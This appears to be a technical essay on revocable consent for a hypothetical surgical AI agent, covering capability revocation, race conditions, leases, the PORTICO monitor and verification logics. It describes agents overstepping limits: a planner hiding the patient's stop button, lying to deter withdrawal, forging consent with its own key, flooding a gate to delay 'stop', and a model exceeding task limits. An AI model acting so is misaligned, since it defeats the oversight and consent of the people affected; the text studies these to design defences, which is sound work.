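| AgentDojo (949) | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo (949) | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent (1,054) | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
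| InjecAgent (1,054) | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

AgentCap also lowered the agents' success rate on tasks without any attack. With GPT-4o, the rate fell by 3.1 percentage points on AgentDojo and 11.7 on InjecAgent; with the other model, it fell by 7.2 and 5.9 points. AgentCap may refuse a legitimate call because, for instance, a prerequisite is missing or no trusted source supports one of the call's details. Every check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, far less than the 2 seconds that Ana's withdrawal may need to reach R.

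These results are good, but each comes from a single run. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their AgentDojo policies before the tests, using the benchmark's own tool and task descriptions. A hospital would have no such complete list of what R might legitimately need to do. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy, which AgentCap enforced as written, had left a field unlabelled or an argument unprotected.

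## How a permission is withdrawn

Ana and the clinician can settle the time, place and number of cuts before the operation begins, but Ana may withdraw her permission at any moment. For some twenty years, researchers repeated the claim that systems built on capabilities could not support withdrawal. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) sets out the reasoning behind this claim. A capability is enough by itself to give access, and only its holder can discard it. Even the creator of the object cannot take it back. So if a hospital gives R a reference to the controller that moves the blade, it seems Ana can only ask R to stop using it.

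### A forwarder and a switch

Miller and colleagues accept both premises but reject the conclusion, because the hospital does not have to give R that particular reference. It can instead give R a reference to a forwarder, a small program that passes commands to the controller, and keep a switch that turns the forwarder off. David Redell described this arrangement in 1974, and programmers call it the caretaker pattern.

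In Ana's case, a trusted program creates the forwarder and the switch, which share one variable:

```
target := bladeController

forwarder:  on any command, if target is set, send the command to target
switch:     on "stop", target := none
```

R receives the forwarder but never the blade controller itself, and Ana's bedside device receives the switch. At 09:30 R sends a cutting command to the forwarder, which passes it to the blade controller, and the blade moves. Ana presses "stop" at 09:31:00. Her message reaches the switch by 09:31:02 and empties the variable. When R sends another cutting command at 09:31:03, the forwarder has nowhere to send it.

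R still holds the forwarder, so strictly speaking, nobody has revoked a capability. As Miller and colleagues put it, the capability remains but has become useless. Every copy becomes useless too. If R had passed the forwarder to the vessel-sealing device V, Ana's "stop" would cut off V as well, even if she did not know that V had a copy.

Forwarders make audits harder. Miller and Shapiro discuss a proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to use an object, but the list would omit anyone whose access runs through a forwarder. An auditor checking the blade controller's list would find only the forwarder, even while R was cutting. To find out what R can do, the auditor must also know how the forwarder behaves and whether its switch is on.

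The commands for closing a wound need a separate route, since Ana may need them most just after she withdraws.

### Membranes

Miller and Shapiro mention in a footnote that a simple caretaker works only if the target never gives its users direct access to itself. Suppose R sends a status request through the forwarder, and the blade controller replies with a reference to the blade's motor. R can now command the motor directly, so when Ana withdraws permission, the forwarder stops working but R can still move the blade.

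A membrane is a forwarder that also wraps every reference passing through it. Murray's *Analysing Object-Capability Security* describes a revocable version. In Ana's case, the membrane intercepts the controller's reply, creates a new forwarder for the motor and gives R that forwarder instead. Both forwarders depend on the same switch, so a single "stop" ends R's access to the controller and the motor. If the motor later returns a reference to its power supply, the membrane wraps that too. Keil and Thiemann's *Efficient Dynamic Access Analysis Using JavaScript Proxies* (2013) describes the same principle in web programming, where reading any property of a wrapped object returns another wrapped object.

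The membrane has to wrap references in both directions. If R could send the controller a direct reference to itself, the controller could use it to send R a reference to the motor without going through the membrane.

Murray used a model checker to test whether the holder of a membrane could ever obtain a direct reference to something behind it. It found no way to do so, either in a language whose programs run one step at a time or in an operating system where programs run concurrently.

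This result depends on the system recognising references. In some systems a capability is a long, unguessable string of characters, which a program can send inside an ordinary message. A membrane that treats the message as data will let the string through unwrapped. Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ* (2011), report a related failure in TahoeLAFS, a file system that uses such strings. Its designers intended that someone with read-only access to a folder could get only read-only access to the files inside, but the paper shows how to break this rule.

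A membrane also cannot take back information. If R received images of Ana's arm at 09:20, it still has them after she withdraws at 09:31. She can stop R from requesting more images through the membrane, but removing the old ones requires a duty to delete them.

### A cut after the switch is off

A caretaker should guarantee that the forwarder sends nothing on after the switch is off. Stefan and Mitchell tested this with Murϕ, a model checker that prints the steps leading to any violation it finds. Their model gives each message a time stamp from a shared counter and records when the switch last changed. For every forwarder F with switch E, the requirement is

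¬∃m: sender(m) = F ∧ off(E) ∧ time(E) < time(m)

Here m is a message, time(m) is when it was sent, and time(E) is when the switch last changed. No message may come from F after the switch turns off.

They ran the model in two settings. The first represented a sequential programming language, with only one message in transit at a time, and Murϕ found no violation. The second represented distributed systems and operating systems, with room for two to four messages at once. There Murϕ found an attack on a version of the caretaker in which the forwarder and the switch are separate objects that communicate by messages. For Ana and R, it would run as follows:

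1. R sends a cutting command to the forwarder.
2. The forwarder sends a query to the switch.
3. The switch returns "on".
4. Ana's device turns the switch off.
5. The device receives confirmation that the switch is off.
6. The forwarder sends R's command to the blade controller.

After step 5, Ana's screen could correctly show that R's permission has ended, and the blade would still cut her. No component has malfunctioned, because the forwarder checked the switch as intended, but it acted on a result that was out of date.

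Murray had already found this race with a different tool, and there too it was harmless in the sequential setting. Stefan and Mitchell then reproduced it in running code, with the forwarder, the switch and the target in three separate processes.

The repair puts the check and the forwarding into one object, a gate that holds the on/off setting and handles one message at a time. A "stop" can therefore take effect before or after a command, but never between the check and the forwarding. Murϕ explored 13,720,000 states of the repaired version and found no violation.

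That is weaker evidence than the attack, because a single trace proves that a design is unsafe, whereas the absence of one proves only that this model is safe. The model has a small, fixed set of objects, which cannot create new ones.

The repair also allows the "stop" message to be delayed. Stefan and Mitchell tried a stricter requirement that ignores when messages were sent, and Murϕ produced a trace in which "stop" was sent first but handled last. An untrusted R could cause this by flooding the gate with harmless status requests, keeping Ana's message waiting in the queue. The 2-second limit on her withdrawal has to hold even while R does this. Stefan and Mitchell suggest making the person who revokes and the gate a single object, so that "stop" no longer crosses a shared network. For Ana, this could mean a button wired directly to the gate.

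In their model, each message to the switch flips it. This would be a bad choice for a hospital, because a frightened patient who pressed the button twice would turn R's permission back on. Ana's switch should only turn the permission off, and granting it again should require a new consent record.

### Between the check and the cut

Programmers call this kind of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use error. A check establishes whether a permission holds at one moment, c, and the action takes effect at a later moment, e. If the withdrawal arrives at moment a, the system acts on a stale answer whenever

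c < a < e

The remedy is to make the check and the action indivisible, or at least to bring them as close together as possible. Stefan and Mitchell's gate does this for sending a command. But the command takes time to reach the blade, and the blade takes time to move. A "stop" that arrives during this period is too late for the gate to act on, even though the blade may not have cut Ana yet. So the last check should be as near to the motor as possible.

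No design can close the gap completely. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp), a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, describes an unavoidable race between using a permission and revoking it. The two can happen in different places before news of either reaches the other. The draft concludes that a system should require the current state of a permission when it acts, instead of relying on a check made when someone issued the permission.

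Because of the race, no plan that ever cuts can satisfy the rule that R never cuts after Ana withdraws. For any trace in which R is cutting at 09:30:00, the world model also contains one that is identical until Ana withdraws at 09:29:59, since she may withdraw at any moment. If her message takes the full 2 seconds, R has received the same information in both traces by 09:30:00. It therefore cuts in both, and the second trace breaks the rule.

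The specification has to allow for the delay. Suppose that after "stop" reaches the gate, any command already on its way needs up to 0.1 seconds to reach the blade, and that the blade needs up to 0.4 seconds to halt. The guarantee is then

∀τ ∈ Tr(π), ∀w, ∀t: withdraw(Ana, τ, w) ∧ t > w + 2.5 s → ¬cutting(R, Ana, τ, t)

R is therefore not cutting Ana at any time more than 2.5 seconds after she withdraws consent, unless she has since given new consent. If the blade cannot halt during a stroke, and a stroke can take 10 seconds, the limit rises to 2 + 0.1 + 10 = 12.1 seconds. Making such a blade interruptible would help Ana far more than speeding up the network.

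It is better to measure withdrawal from the moment Ana presses the button and to state the allowed delay openly, so that a slower network causes the proof to fail. Defining withdrawal as the moment the message arrives would avoid mentioning the delay and make the rule look stronger, but it would permit any delay. If the hospital moved the button to a slower network and "stop" took a minute to arrive, R could keep cutting Ana for that minute and still comply with the rule.

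### Checking throughout an action

Most access control makes one decision, when someone asks to open a file or start a program. Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's usage control model, UCON (2004), extends the decision over the whole period of use. In simplified form, its rule for ongoing authorisation is

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬p(attributes of s, attributes of o, r)

Here s is the subject using a right r over an object o, and p is the condition that must stay true. The system must stop the use as soon as p becomes false, even though the use was permitted when it began.

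UCON's decisions can depend on authorisations, obligations and conditions. Authorisations concern the attributes of the subject and object, such as whether Ana's record is in force. Obligations are acts someone must perform, such as the clinician continuing to watch while R cuts. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as whether it is still before 10:54. Attributes can also change through use, so the system can count an operation as it happens.

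The difference matters when an action takes time. Suppose R begins a 10-second stroke at 09:30:55 and Ana's "stop" arrives at 09:31:00. With a single check at the start, the blade keeps moving until 09:31:05, whereas with ongoing control, the monitor halts it soon after 09:31:00. Ongoing control fits the temporal rule from the previous section, which requires Ana's consent to be in force at every moment of cutting.

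In a real machine, "ongoing" may mean a check at regular intervals. If the monitor checks every half second, the worst-case delay grows by half a second, and the guarantee has to include it. Halting partway through a stroke can also do harm, for instance if the blade is next to a blood vessel. The specification should list any movements that R may finish and their maximum durations. Otherwise R's planner could treat the rest of the operation as one movement.

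### Renewing or cancelling

A permission can last until someone cancels it, or it can expire quickly unless someone renews it, which computer scientists call a lease. A lost cancellation message leaves the first kind of permission in force after someone has tried to withdraw it, while a lost renewal message can end a lease that someone wanted to continue.

Suppose Ana withdraws at 09:31 but the link to R's gate has failed. If she gave a permission that lasts until someone cancels it, R can go on cutting until its time limit at 10:54, 83 minutes later. With the 30-second tokens described earlier, her withdrawal only has to reach the component that issues them. That takes up to 2 seconds, and R's last permission lapses at most 30 seconds later, so R must not start any cut more than 32 seconds after she withdraws.

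Shorter leases reduce this delay but make unnecessary stops more likely. With one-second leases, the limit would be 3 seconds, but one lost renewal would halt the blade even though Ana had not withdrawn permission. Cancellation is faster, so the lease works best as a backup. Bucci and colleagues similarly treat a fixed lifetime as a way to limit the use of stale permissions, not as a substitute for revocation.

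They also warn against reading too much into a renewal. When a computer refreshes a token at night, nobody has reconsidered the task the token serves. An automatic renewal for R shows only that the issuer has received no withdrawal. The system could ask Ana each time, but Bucci and colleagues point out that people who face too many requests tend to grant broad permission just to stop the interruptions.

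When a system cannot determine whether a permission still holds, the default is to refuse the action. Designers can make exceptions, for example in safety-critical systems, if they justify them explicitly. If R loses contact with the issuer, it should stop all cutting, but closing a wound is a good candidate for an exception.

Ana may also lose the ability to withdraw her permission. Bucci and colleagues propose that systems track whether a person can still direct what an agent does in her name, with states ranging from normal to permanently incapacitated. If she is impaired, the system stops accepting her new instructions as authoritative and does only what she authorised in advance for that state. This is sensible protection against a confused "yes", but R might also ignore a slurred "stop", since that is a new instruction too, unless Ana's record deals with this case. Anyone should be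 able to make R stop cutting, even someone who isn't competent to consent. If Ana faints, her permission should lapse, because she gave it on the understanding that she could withdraw it at any moment.

### Withdrawal and annulment

Ana's withdrawal at 09:31 ends her permission from then on, but does not turn the cut that R made at 09:10 into a violation. Under Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people may likewise withdraw consent to the processing of their personal data at any time, and this does not affect the lawfulness of processing already done. Withdrawing must also be as easy as consenting. By that standard, if Ana agreed by pressing a button, she should not have to fill in a form to withdraw.

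Lawyers distinguish two ways to remove a norm from a legal system. Abrogation ends the norm for the future and leaves its past effects in place, while annulment treats it as invalid from the start and undoes those effects. Governatori and Rotolo have modelled both in a defeasible logic whose rules include times, because the status of an act can depend on when someone assesses it. Let permitted(t | t′) mean that, as assessed at t′, R had permission for a cut it made at t.

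If Ana withdraws at 09:31:

permitted(09:10 | 09:20) = true

permitted(09:10 | 09:40) = true

Now suppose that at 09:35 the hospital discovers that someone obtained her consent by telling her, falsely, that she would lose the arm if she waited. Her consent was never valid, so the hospital annuls it:

permitted(09:10 | 09:20) = true

permitted(09:10 | 09:40) = false

Although annulment cannot restore Ana's skin, it can correct the record so that nobody counts the operation as one she validly allowed. It can also support a claim for compensation, and it may affect what others are allowed to do with the results, such as tissue that R has removed.

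A verifier can check the effects of withdrawal before the operation, because they concern only what R does after the withdrawal. It cannot guarantee that nobody will later annul the consent. If the specification counted a cut as a violation whenever a later discovery might invalidate the consent, and the world model allowed such a discovery after any cut, every plan that treats Ana would fail. So the verifier has to assume the clinician's attestation is true, and the procedures for reviewing an operation should handle annulment.

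R's duty to close the wound should survive an annulment as well as a withdrawal. The duty survives both if it arises from the cut itself, as in the eFLINT example, and not from Ana's consent.

### PORTICO

Researchers have begun to build revocable permissions for AI agents. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor for agents that write software. These agents often get broad access for a whole task, although they need some files for only one step. Santos-Grueiro calls access that remains after it is needed "lingering authority".

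PORTICO starts from a written contract for each task. The contract states what the agent may use at first, what it may request later, which events end those extra permissions and what it may never do. In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to `api.py` and carry the change over to `serialization.py`. At first it can use only `api.py`, a test file and the test command.

If the agent tries to read some unrelated packaging notes, PORTICO rejects the request because no rule in the contract allows it. If the agent requests `serialization.py`, a rule matches, so PORTICO opens a grant episode and creates handles. These are references with identifiers such as `g0001:r1`, each tied to one episode, one file and one kind of access. The request itself does not read or change anything. The handles appear among the agent's options at its next turn, and the agent uses them to read and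 edit the file. When the tests pass, PORTICO closes the episode and removes the handles from the agent's options. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO rejects it before it has any effect.

An action can go ahead only if

global_ok ∧ phase_ok ∧ (initial ∨ live)

In words, no general ban applies, the action fits the current phase of the task, and the agent is using either its initial access or a handle from an episode that is still open.

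Only trusted events can close an episode, such as a test run that the monitor itself started, a change of phase in the software that manages the task, or a revocation by an authenticated person. The planner may write that a subtask is complete or that it needs more time, but PORTICO logs this as untrusted text that can neither close nor extend a grant. Once an episode closes, the agent needs a new trusted event, such as human approval, to regain the same access.

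For R, the closing events could be Ana's "stop", the 10:54 limit and the clinician's confirmation that the tumour is out. If R's planner writes "Ana is happy to continue", that does not change the permission. The numbered handles also keep old commands from taking effect after consent is renewed. Suppose Ana withdraws at 09:31 and signs a new consent at 09:40. If the hospital used a plain switch and turned it back on, a cutting command delayed in the network since 09:30 could get through. With numbered handles, the new consent starts a new episode with a new number, so the monitor rejects the delayed command because it carries the old one.

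#### Comparison with a twin that never revokes

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that had the same initial access and received the same grants at the same turns, but never closed them. In one test, the agent tried to reread a file after its episode had closed. In others, a fixed script or a language model used a handle once legitimately, then tried to use it again after closure.

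| Test | PORTICO | Twin without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Later rereads permitted | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Stale writes carried out, fixed script | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Stale file, version-control and network actions carried out, live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the reread test, both systems completed all ten tasks and made the same decisions until the episode closed, so the difference comes from revocation alone. The designs make that difference almost inevitable, because PORTICO is built to reject old handles and the twin has no mechanism for doing so. The tests show that PORTICO's mechanism works as designed. They do not measure how often an agent would reuse old access unprompted, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim that they do.

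The main experiments used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight model. A small additional experiment tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on three tasks each. With PORTICO, GPT-5.5 and Claude completed all three tasks and Gemini completed one, all without violations. The results were the same with the non-revoking twin. With unrestricted access, GPT-5.5 went outside the task's limits in two of its three runs.

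PORTICO also hides expired handles from the planner, on the theory that a model will keep planning around options it can see. The evidence for this is mixed. Santos-Grueiro built a version that showed the planner a broad range of options but enforced the same rules. In tests of behaviour after closure, the broad version blocked 84 forbidden proposals and PORTICO blocked 67. In another set of tasks, the broad version blocked 39 and PORTICO blocked 48. Neither version let a forbidden action through, so the protection comes from the check at execution.

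#### Costs and limits

Agents completed fewer tasks when their permissions could be revoked. In a suite of 185 coding runs, they finished 161 with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of permitted tools. In supplementary tests on real software projects, they succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model with PORTICO, and in all 42 with a system that had no revocation. Some contracts closed an episode too early or provided no trusted way to reopen it, and some agents did not ask for a new grant. Closing an episode too early is more serious in surgery. If a scan wrongly showed that the tumour was out, R would lose its permission to cut while part of the tumour was still in Ana's arm, and she would have to consent again.

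PORTICO recorded no violations in its main test suites, but the same written contract defined both what the monitor should block and what the scorer should count as a violation. This result shows that PORTICO enforces its contracts but does not show that the contracts are right. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately added a forbidden file to a contract's list of permitted requests, the monitor allowed the agent to access it. The tests of access after closure are better in this respect because they were scored using separate files that the monitor never read.

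Every action must also pass through the monitor. If R had a second connection to the blade's motor, it could still run the blade after its handles were closed. The tests handled the planner's requests one at a time, so the race that Stefan and Mitchell found could not occur. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that a system handling several calls at once would have to check each handle again immediately before the action takes effect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) traces both lingering authority and check-to-use races to systems that check a permission once and then trust it indefinitely. PORTICO corrects this between the planner's turns, but a blade that is already moving also needs a check within the turn.

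## Proving that a plan respects consent that may be withdrawn

A monitor can block a cut after Ana withdraws, but it cannot undo a wound that R has already opened. Before the first incision, the verifier therefore has to establish that R's plan copes with a withdrawal at any point. It needs one rule that joins the limits on scope, time and number of uses to the test for withdrawal. Let D(R) again contain R and every device that acts on its commands. The full rule is

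∀τ ∈ Tr(π), ∀t, ∀a, ∀d ∈ D(R): cross(d, Ana, a, τ, t) → ∃ρ: covers(ρ, d, a, τ, t) ∧ window(ρ, t) ∧ once(ρ, τ, t) ∧ standing(ρ, τ, t)

This means that whenever R crosses Ana's boundary, some consent record covers the action, the record's time window is open, R has not used it up, and Ana has not withdrawn it since she granted it. The condition once(ρ, τ, t) counts each operation as one use, however many strokes of the blade it takes.

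The word "since" needs care. In its usual definition, φ S ψ requires φ only after the moment at which ψ held. If Ana's device logs "yes" and "stop" in the same tick of its clock, her consent still counts as in force. Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2023), in *Enforcing the GDPR*, define an "inclusive since", written Ŝ, which requires φ at that first moment too. It gives the safer answer here:

standing(ρ) = ¬withdraw(Ana, ρ) Ŝ grant(Ana, ρ)

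In the examples below, a withdrawal takes effect at once, which keeps them short. The real rule has to allow for the 2.5 seconds that a "stop" may take to reach the blade and halt it.

### Withdrawal as Ana's free choice

Suppose hospital records show that 1 patient in 500 withdraws consent during an operation like Ana's. A world model could then assign withdrawal a probability of 0.2%. If the specification allows violations with a probability of up to 1%, the verifier will accept a plan that ignores withdrawals altogether, because R can break the rule only in the 0.2% of operations in which a patient tells it to stop.

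So the world model should let Ana either keep or withdraw her consent at every step, without assigning a probability to either choice. A plan passes only if R follows the rule whether or not she withdraws.

In runtime enforcement, a trusted program watches a running system and corrects it. Designers sort events into those the program can suppress, those it can cause and those it can only observe. Hublet and colleagues put a user's consent and its revocation in the last group. This matters because the formula "no data use without consent" is true if nobody uses the data, but also if the system manufactures the consent.

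*Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) presents WhyEnf, a tool that checks whether a program can enforce a given rule. If someone marks data use as an event that the program can only observe, WhyEnf reports that the rule is unenforceable. It suggests making data use suppressible, or making consent or another legal ground causable. If consent were causable, software could press "yes" for Ana.

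### Five steps and six traces

Ana's operation has five steps: clean, incise, excise, suture and dress. The middle three cut or pierce her skin, and in this example only those three count as crossings. Ana may withdraw before any of the five steps or not at all, which gives six traces. The table shows which crossings R makes after she withdraws, under three plans.

| Ana withdraws before | Fixed sequence | Stop, or close an open wound | Stop at once |
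|---|---|---|---|
| clean | incise, excise, suture | none | none |
| incise | incise, excise, suture | none | none |
| excise | excise, suture | suture | none, but the wound stays open |
| suture | suture | suture | none, but the wound stays open |
| dress | none | none | none |
| (never) | none | none | none |

Under the fixed sequence, R carries out all five steps whatever Ana does, and it breaks the rule in four of the six traces. A more careful plan has R stop if there is no wound yet and close the wound if there is one. Most people would want this from a surgeon, yet R still breaks the rule in two traces, because suturing is a crossing. If R simply stops, it keeps the rule in all six traces but leaves Ana with an open wound in two.

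A hospital would surely also forbid leaving a wound open. But if the specification includes that rule, no plan that cuts Ana can pass. If R makes the incision in some trace of a plan, then because Ana's choice is free, the plan has another trace that is identical up to the end of the incision, when she withdraws consent. R then either sutures, which is a crossing without consent, or leaves the wound open. R could ask for fresh consent to the stitches, but Ana is free to refuse. A human surgeon who stepped in would lack her consent too. The verifier therefore accepts only plans that never operate, as it did under the plain rule.

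### A permission to close that survives withdrawal

The conflict disappears if Ana signs two records before the operation. The first, ρ₁, covers the operation. The second, ρ₂, lets R close the wound it has made, from the first incision until the wound is shut. Ana can withdraw ρ₂ at any time before the first incision, and R may not make an incision unless ρ₂ is in force. After the first incision, her "stop" ends only ρ₁.

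The full rule can stay the same because it only requires some record to cover each crossing. If Ana withdraws before R excises the tumour or before it sutures, ρ₂ covers the stitches. The plan that either stops or closes the wound now passes in all six traces.

A verifier can prove an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every event preserves. It would not normally list traces, because if Ana could withdraw in any of the 6,840 seconds between 09:00 and 10:54, or never, there would already be 6,841 to list. Here the invariant is that whenever R's wound is open, ρ₂ is in force. At the start there is no wound. R can open one only while ρ₂ is in force, and from then on a withdrawal does not affect ρ₂, which ends only when the wound is closed. So whenever Ana withdraws, R has permission to close any open wound.

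Permission alone does not make R close the wound, so the specification also needs a duty with a deadline:

□((open ∧ withdrawn) → ◇≤d closed)

Allowing 2.5 seconds for the blade to halt and 6 minutes for the stitches, d is 6 minutes and 2.5 seconds.

The permission that remains after Ana withdraws consent also needs a narrow scope. A planner that loses its reward when she withdraws has an incentive to classify as many actions as possible as "closing". For example, it might remove the rest of the tumour while trimming the edges of the wound. The record should therefore allow stitches in the existing wound but no removal of tissue.

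#### Can Ana still refuse the stitches?

The obvious objection is that Ana can no longer withdraw part of her consent. For up to six minutes, R may push a needle through her skin while she tells it to stop, which seems to be what the exception was supposed to rule out.

A person's earlier agreement is, on its own, a weak reason to continue a plan after she withdraws consent, because a right to withdraw lets a later refusal override that agreement. Many legal systems let a competent adult refuse treatment even when the refusal is dangerous.

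A better reply is that the incision has changed what a withdrawal can achieve. If Ana says "stop" at 08:55, her arm stays intact, but by 09:31 the choice is between stitches and an open wound. Most patients who shout "stop" at that point presumably want the cutting to end and have no view about the stitches, so closing the wound is a sensible default. But some might prefer a temporary dressing or a human surgeon, and the default would override that preference.

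It is possible to give this choice back. The rule against leaving a wound open exists for Ana's benefit, so in Hohfeld's terms it gives her a claim, and she can waive it. The specification could offer her a second, separate refusal:

□((open ∧ withdrawn) → ◇≤d (closed ∨ closingRefused))

If Ana refuses the stitches, ρ₂ ends, R puts down its instruments, and the clinician takes over. The verifier treats this refusal as another free choice. The proof still holds because an open wound is no longer a violation once Ana has accepted it.

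The two refusals should have different conditions. Any patient, however confused, should be able to stop the cutting, but refusing closure might require the clinician to attest that Ana is competent. If the clinician wrongly judged her incompetent, R would then stitch her arm against her valid refusal. Where adhesive strips would hold the wound shut, a better plan is to use them, because R can then close the wound without piercing anything.

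General guidance on AI agents also addresses more than how to halt them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends ways to redirect an agent partway through a task without ending the whole workflow. It makes whoever controls the environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines who may interrupt an agent, in what sequence, and who is liable for a wrongful stop. For R, the sequence is the part a specification can settle in advance.

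### Keeping Ana able to withdraw

A plan can also pass by reducing Ana's opportunities to withdraw consent. Suppose R first moves an instrument tray, which pushes her bedside device out of reach, and then carries out the fixed sequence. If the world model equates withdrawing with pressing the button, Ana can withdraw only before R moves the tray. In one of the plan's two traces, she withdraws at the start and R does nothing; in the other, she never withdraws and R completes the operation. Both traces satisfy the full rule, and R does not need the permission to close. A planner that searches for plans with easy proofs might well find this one.

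A rule about single traces cannot directly exclude a plan under which Ana is unable to reach the button, because the resulting trace may contain the same events as one in which she could reach it and chose not to press it. The specification therefore has to state what Ana is able to do.

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman designed alternating-time temporal logic for such statements. Their paper *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002) explains that linear-time logic can express claims about all paths that a system might follow, and branching-time logic can also express the claim that some path exists. Their logic adds claims about the possible outcomes of a game between the system and its environment. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the group C can choose its actions so that φ comes true, in Jamroga's words "no matter what the agents outside C do".

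With a time bound added, Ana's requirement is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□(operating → ⟨⟨Ana⟩⟩◇≤2s stopReceived)

A group with no members can guarantee only what happens on every path, so the first part means "always, whatever anyone does". The whole formula requires that at every moment of the operation, Ana can get a "stop" through within 2 seconds, even if R does its best to prevent it. A branching-time formula would be too weak, because it would hold if any path led to a withdrawal, including one where R chooses to hand the device back.

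Jamroga also points out that strategies in this logic are revocable, which suits consent well. When the formula inside the brackets is evaluated, Ana can choose again, even if she has followed a strategy of letting R continue until then.

But the formula can be true even when Ana does not know how to withdraw her consent. Suppose R's screen shows two unmarked buttons, one for "stop" and one for "continue". The formula is true because Ana has an action that would stop R, but she does not know which button to press. The specification would also need to require that she knows how to withdraw.

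A simpler repair is available for a verifier that can check only single traces. The world model can treat Ana's attempt to withdraw, whether she reaches for the button or says "stop", as the free choice, and treat whether her message is delivered as dependent on the room. The 2.5-second limit on cutting after a withdrawal then runs from her attempt.

If the tray has pushed the device out of reach, the plan has a trace in which Ana tries to withdraw and R keeps cutting, so the verifier rejects the plan. This check works only if the world model correctly describes how far Ana can reach.

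A plan can also make withdrawal unlikely without making it impossible. Suppose the specification again tolerates violations with a probability of up to 1%, R follows the fixed sequence, and Ana has a 2% chance of withdrawing before one of the first four steps, so the plan fails. If R first tells her, falsely, that she could lose the use of her hand if she stops, her chance of withdrawing might drop to 0.5%, and the plan would pass. The ability formula would hold too, because she can still press the button. When the verifier treats withdrawal as a free choice, the false warning doesn't help the plan pass, because the fixed sequence fails in the same four traces with or without it. Ana still needs the approved list of messages to protect her from the warning itself.

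### Limits on what unknown code can cause

The verifier can examine the plans that R's planner submits but not the planner itself. So it would be useful to prove facts about the trusted gate in front of the blade that hold no matter what the planner does.

Ordinary program verification is of limited help here because it typically proves that a sufficient condition leads to a result. For example, it can prove that a bank's transfer function moves the money when given the right password, but this doesn't rule out money leaving the account in some other way. Ana's rule instead states a necessary condition, since R may cut *only if* she has consented.

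Mackay, Drossopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity Specifications for Robustness*, offer three operators for statements of this kind:

- **from A to B onlyIf C**: the system can get from state A to state B, in any number of steps, only if C holds at the outset.
- **from A next B onlyIf C**: the same, for a single step.
- **from A to B onlyThrough C**: the system can get from A to B only if C holds at some point in between.

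#### The bank account

Their main example has three versions of a bank, all with the same transfer function, which checks the account's password. In the first version, nobody can change a password once it is set. In the second, anyone can replace it. In the third, replacing it requires the old password.

The second version is unsafe, because a thief can set a new password and then use it to make a transfer. Yet each function works as described, and all three versions satisfy the rule that the balance falls in a single step only if outside code calls the transfer function with the current password. The specification that tells them apart is

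from a.balance = b to a.balance < b onlyIf some outside object has access to a.password

The first and third versions satisfy this and the second does not.

The argument for the third version is roughly as follows. Only the bank's own functions can change the balance or the password. Transferring money and changing the password both require the current password, and no function reveals it. So if no outside object has the password now, then after any one call the balance will be no lower and still no outside object will have the password. The same reasoning applies to each later call.

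A direct proof would have to cover infinitely many possible outside programs. Mackay and colleagues reduce the problem to a finite set of facts about the bank's functions. They checked their logic and the proof for their bank in the Coq proof assistant. Chainmail, a 2020 language for such "holistic specifications", could already express the requirement but had no logic for proving it.

In Ana's case, her device's signing key takes the place of the password. Suppose the hospital adds a function that any program can call to register a replacement device. R's planner could then register its own key, sign a consent in Ana's name and start cutting, even though the gate still checks every signature.

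The choice of operator matters for withdrawal. If R may reach a cut only *through* a state in which Ana consents, then a cut at 09:40 satisfies the rule even if she consented at 08:50 and withdrew at 09:31. The single-step operator avoids this:

from idle(blade) next cutting(blade) onlyIf standing(ρ)

#### Calling the planner

The 2022 logic does not allow trusted code to call untrusted code, which a monitor must do whenever it gets the next action from R's planner. *Reasoning about External Calls* (Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. In its example, a shop passes its account to an unknown buyer and requests payment. Anyone with the account can pay money in, but taking money out also requires a key. If no outside object that the buyer can reach has the key, and the shop's own code never gives the key out, the balance cannot fall during the call, whatever the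 buyer's code does.

This guarantee deliberately ends when the call returns, because somebody must hold the key for the account to be usable. Ana's device likewise has to hold her signing key, but the planner must have no way to reach that key while it runs.

Both logics assume a programming language with private fields and references that nobody can forge. The 2025 language is also sequential, so its proofs do not cover the race between a cutting command and a "stop". Proofs about references in a computer's memory also do not cover physical effects, such as an armrest pushing Ana's arm against the blade.

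### Proofs attached to requests and plans

Proof-carrying authorization, an idea from around 2000, requires whoever makes a request to prove that it is allowed. R would send each cutting command with a proof that the policy allows the cut. R would build the proof from statements that Ana and the clinician had signed, and the gate would only have to check it.

A proof built from signed statements suits a grant of consent better than a withdrawal, because it stays valid when someone adds another statement. If R proves at 09:00 that Ana said yes, her "stop" at 09:31 does not invalidate that proof. The policy must therefore also require something short-lived, such as a lease.

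A proof can also accompany a whole plan. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020), in *Proof-Carrying Plans*, note that nobody has fully verified a mainstream AI planner, so they verify its output instead. Their judgements have the form

Γ ⊢ {P} ⇝ {Q} | f

where Γ describes what each action requires and changes, and f is a plan that leads from state P to state Q. In their example, a robot hand picks up block a and puts it on block b. The proof checks that the hand is empty before it picks up the block, that nothing lies on top of b, and so on. The proof assistant Agda checks the result and can turn it into executable code.

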